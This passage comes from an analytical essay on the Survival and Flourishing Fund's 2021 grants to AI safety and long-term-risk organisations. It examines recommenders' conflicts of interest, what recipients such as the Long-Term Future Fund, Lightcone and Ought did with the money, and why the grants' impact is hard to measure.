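His statement is true for 2021-H2 by his own definition, but only barely if Lightcone is excluded. It isn't true for 2021-H1 or for 2021 as a whole. The two broader counts also treat a host's name as a brand, which is debatable for Alpenglow and GovAI because both worked on government policy.

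Mowshowitz also claimed, more broadly, that the effective altruism movement had "largely captured" the round. He meant that recommenders trusted its members more readily and understood their plans more easily, and that most recommenders reasoned in its terms. Effective altruist groups might have done well because recommenders favoured them, or because they were the ones that applied with plans for the long-term future. Outsiders can't tell which from the grant table without the names of the rejected applicants. Mowshowitz's testimony is the best evidence of favouritism, but he disagreed with most of the other recommenders.

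He was especially wary of regranting, because passing money from one of the movement's funds to another could hide who was responsible for a decision. He thought the $699,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund was far too much, but admitted he might be wrong. Hoskin viewed the Long-Term Future Fund more favourably. He criticised its public reporting, which was months out of date, but donated to it himself that year because he valued its support for individual researchers. He had also asked AI safety organisations which other group they would most like to see funded, and the Long-Term Future Fund was the clear favourite. Some may have named it because they hoped for a grant, but Hoskin thought most of the answers were sincere.

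### Conflicts of interest

Habryka led LessWrong and Lightcone and was one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers. He was a recommender in both 2021 rounds, and those organisations received $1.73 million in the first and $2.30 million in the second, about a fifth of SFF's money for the year. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, received $303,000 in the round where she was a recommender.

Under the recusal rule, the 2021-H2 group recused Mowshowitz from Lightcone because he wrote often on LessWrong and had a close friend on its team. He believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money he would have given it. At first he wasn't sure the recusal was necessary, but he came to think it was right.

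It is unclear whether the same rule applied in 2021-H1. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not state a rule on conflicts when it announced that round's grants. Recommenders in later rounds also declared their conflicts and voted on recusals, so this may have been standard practice, but that doesn't establish that Grace and Habryka stayed out of the decisions on their own organisations in the first round. There is also no sign that they took part.

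The recusal rule left gaps even when recommenders followed it. A recused recommender could still assess organisations competing with their own for the same money. They could also answer colleagues' questions in the meeting, while most applicants had only a form and perhaps a phone call. Two recommenders might favour each other's organisations without breaking the rule. Mowshowitz didn't see this happen, but outsiders can't check because both rounds had anonymous recommenders.

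Less direct ties are harder to classify. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports that the Long-Term Future Fund gave $177,000 to help set up GovAI as an independent charity and $25,000 to the co-founder of AI Safety Support. SFF funded both organisations that year. Someone who has backed a project through one fund knows more about it than most people but has a reason to want the earlier decision to look good. It isn't known whether the recommenders treated such ties as conflicts.

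The rule also covered only recommenders. Critch, SFF's founder, received $898,000 in 2021-H1. SFF hasn't said what part, if any, he played in running that round.

Recusal can't do much about familiarity that falls short of a conflict of interest. In 2021 Mowshowitz advised applicants to associate with insiders, but not so closely that a recommender would have to withdraw. In 2024 he felt surest about a charity when someone he trusted worked there or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive piece of its work himself. He tried to correct for the advantage this gave insiders, but thought he probably hadn't done enough. He apologised to the outsiders whose projects he might have funded if he'd had more time.

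## What the recipients' later records show

The recommenders had to guess what each organisation would do with its money. The recipients' own records can partly check those guesses, though most contain little about any one donor's contribution. The Long-Term Future Fund's records are the easiest to follow because it published most of its grants individually.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021. It turned to SFF to help close the gap, and Bergal and colleagues confirm that it received the first grant, of $675,000. The second grant, of $1,417,000, came at the end of the year. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report it in *Long-Term Future Fund*, alongside $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz.

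Three reports cover the fund's grants for the year. The last column adds up the grants whose descriptions concern AI safety, AI governance or AI forecasting.

| Report | Grants | Total | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | $1,026,000 |
| July 2021 | 18 | $982,469 | at least $633,000 |
| Late 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | at least $1,037,000 |

The 79 grants total $4.7 million, averaging about $60,000, and at least 57% of the money went to AI. If the same share of the $2.1 million from SFF went to AI, the share of funding in SFF's 2021 tables that strictly counts as AI safety would rise from 27% to about 33%.

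Most of the AI money paid for people's time. The fund gave $250,000 to Amon Elders for a PhD, $150,000 to Nick Hay to build simulations in which an AI system must learn to fit in with an existing group, and $35,000 to the independent researcher John Wentworth. The largest AI grant of the year, $305,000, went to a summer fellowship that paired researchers from other fields with AI safety mentors.

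The pattern continued in 2022, with many more small grants for people retraining to work on AI safety. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists roughly 130 AI grants from 2022, worth about $5.6 million. They range from $745 for a participant in a training programme to $401,537 for GovAI. SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, received $316,000. It had seven mentors at the time of the grant and 15 when the fund wrote up the grant. SFF later supported the programme directly, with $639,000 in 2024, and recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's research in 2025.

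SFF doesn't deserve credit for all of this. The fund made its spring grants before SFF had decided anything. The $675,000 equals 22% of what the fund granted in the other two batches of 2021, and the $1,417,000 equals about 12% of the $12.16 million it paid out from January 2022 to April 2023. The reports don't show which grants SFF's money paid for.

Even those percentages may overstate SFF's contribution. With less money, the fund would presumably have cut the grants it rated lowest and kept SERI MATS. It faced a similar choice at the end of 2022, when donations to projects concerned with the long-term future fell and it raised its standard for approving grants. Based on the fund's own ratings, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. SFF's money may mostly have paid for low-rated grants like those.

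The reports also cover the managers' reasons for making a grant much better than they cover its results. Some later notes do describe results. For example, Joe Collman had found a new problem with "debate", a proposed method of supervising AI by having systems argue against each other. But the manager who renewed his grant was uneasy about how little finished research he had produced after several years of funding. Dan Hendrycks never took up his $10,000 grant for a competition to measure happiness better.

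### Four other recipients

LessWrong's team received $1,055,000 in the first round and had renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure by the second. Habryka (2021), in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, explained that the team's work had expanded beyond the website. It had built SFF's grantmaking software, held a five-day retreat for 60–70 people and opened an office in Berkeley for people working on the long-term future. The office opened in August 2021, between the two SFF grants, so SFF's money could well have helped pay for it, but no public accounts link the two. According to figures discussed in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, the offices cost about $3 million to run in 2022, more than both SFF grants combined. Lightcone's other main funders were Open Philanthropy and, in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency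 exchange that collapsed that November.

Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023, about a year and a half after they opened, and published its reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka had come to doubt that supporting the community around the offices was improving the world. He worried, among other things, that people concerned about AI had driven much of the progress towards dangerous systems. His colleague Ben Pace thought for most of the time the offices were open that they were worth running, but that the team could do something better. Few recipients publish doubts as serious as Habryka's, though his were about the offices and their community, not LessWrong, which Lightcone still runs. Lightcone also bought a run-down hotel with a loan of about $16 million from Tallinn and turned it into Lighthaven, which 80,000 Hours' *Lightcone Infrastructure* describes as a campus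 for events and programmes.

David Krueger's research group at Cambridge received $1,000,000 in the first round. The best evidence of its plans is the Long-Term Future Fund's account of its own $200,000 grant to the group that spring, for PhD students and computing. Krueger's new department had only about two graphics processors per student, and his job offer had come too late for students to apply for many of that year's scholarships. EA Funds also says that the first $120,000 of any SFF money for Krueger was to go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. If the parties kept to this deal, SFF's grant added $880,000 to the group's budget and $120,000 to the fund's. The fund also gave $85,530 to one of Krueger's PhD students and paid for a researcher to visit him in 2022. Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal. The group doesn't seem to have published how it spent SFF's grant. Because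 at least two funders paid for the same kinds of things, its papers can't be credited to either one.

Alpenglow, which SFF now lists as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received $1,898,000 over the two rounds. In June 2021 it published *Future Proof*, a report written with the philosopher Toby Ord that recommended ways for the British government to prepare for extreme risks, including those from AI and engineered diseases. SFF planned to pay out its first-round grants that month, so they can't have paid for the writing, but they could have paid for the lobbying and advice that followed. No record links a particular policy change to SFF's money. Such a link would be hard to establish even with full accounts, because governments hear from many advisers and rarely explain whose advice they took.

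Ought received $542,000 in the second round. It was developing Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers. In 2023 Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose as well as profit. SFF's grant may therefore have helped build a commercial product. That isn't necessarily a bad result, since Ought hoped that tools like Elicit would show how to keep AI reasoning open to inspection. But the grant was for general support, and there is no public record of how Ought divided it between Elicit and its research on AI safety.

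### Who still received money in 2026

Of the 39 projects that SFF supported in 2021, 13 appear in its 2026 list, and those 13 had received about half of the 2021 money. They include Lightcone, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Center on Long-Term Risk, AI Impacts, the Topos Institute, AI Safety Camp and the AI Objectives Institute. Eight of the 13 now have money from Moskovitz as well as Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists some of Tallinn's money as a separate addition, which appears after the plus sign here:

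| Recipient | 2021 | Tallinn, 2026 | Moskovitz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | $1,935,000 | $178,000 + $493,000 | $3,011,000 |
| ALLFED | $1,154,000 | $19,000 + $92,000 | $562,000 |
| GovAI | $608,000 | $552,000 + $274,000 | – |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $1,207,000 | $5,000 | – |

Repeat funding is evidence that an organisation survived and that somebody with money to direct still believed in it. That has some value, because evaluators had five years to notice a recipient that was dishonest or plainly incompetent. Repeat funding is weaker evidence that the 2021 grant did any good, because recommenders are asked what the next dollar would achieve, which depends on an organisation's plans and other income as well as its past. Mowshowitz saw a danger that nobody would recheck the first decision when grants were repeated, and that applies here too. Moskovitz's support isn't a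 fully independent second opinion, as Open Philanthropy was already one of Lightcone's main funders before he joined SFF's rounds.

The amounts also vary too much to be a measure of past success. ALLFED got $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025, and the amount rose again in 2026. The AI Objectives Institute got $538,000 in 2024, nothing in 2025 and $312,000 in 2026. The value of what either had done in 2021 is unlikely to have changed that much from year to year.

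The Long-Term Future Fund, Krueger's group and Ought are absent from SFF's lists for 2024 to 2026. They may have applied unsuccessfully, found money elsewhere or not applied, so their absence doesn't prove that they failed.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Nearly all the 2021 grants were for general support, which an organisation can spend on whatever it thinks best. That flexibility helps the organisation but makes the grant's effect hard to evaluate. Suppose a charity has $600,000 and three projects that cost $300,000 each. It will fund the best two. If SFF then gives it $300,000, the money pays for the third, even if the charity thanks SFF for the first in its annual report. And if another donor sees the grant and gives $200,000 less, SFF has added only $100,000 to the charity's budget. The other $200,000 has in effect gone to whatever that donor supports instead.

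Restricting a grant to one project doesn't fully solve this. When the Long-Term Future Fund considered paying $72,827 for a workshop run by Conjecture, an AI safety company, the manager in charge worried that Conjecture might have held the workshop anyway and would spend the money it saved on something worse. He also had doubts about the company's leadership. Given these concerns, he estimated the grant was about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he didn't consider the figure very reliable.

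Other donors were active in 2021. When the Long-Term Future Fund helped GovAI become an independent charity, another funder paid $80,000 of the $257,000 budget. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, thought that its grants to PhD students had mostly helped them start sooner and had rarely changed their careers, since talented students usually find funding elsewhere. An SFF grant could have had a similarly modest effect on a well-connected organisation, but might have made more difference to an obscure one, because fewer other donors would have funded it.

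The usual way to estimate such effects is to compare the organisations that got money with similar ones that didn't. Only SFF could do this for 2021, because the rejected applicants' names are not public. It could start with any applicants that got nothing because they narrowly missed their own minimum, and pair each with a funded one that the recommenders liked no better. Following up these pairs would be more informative than looking at the funded organisations alone, although there may have been too few pairs in 2021 to support a firm conclusion.

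Neither SFF nor any independent evaluator appears to have published an assessment of what the 2021 grants achieved.
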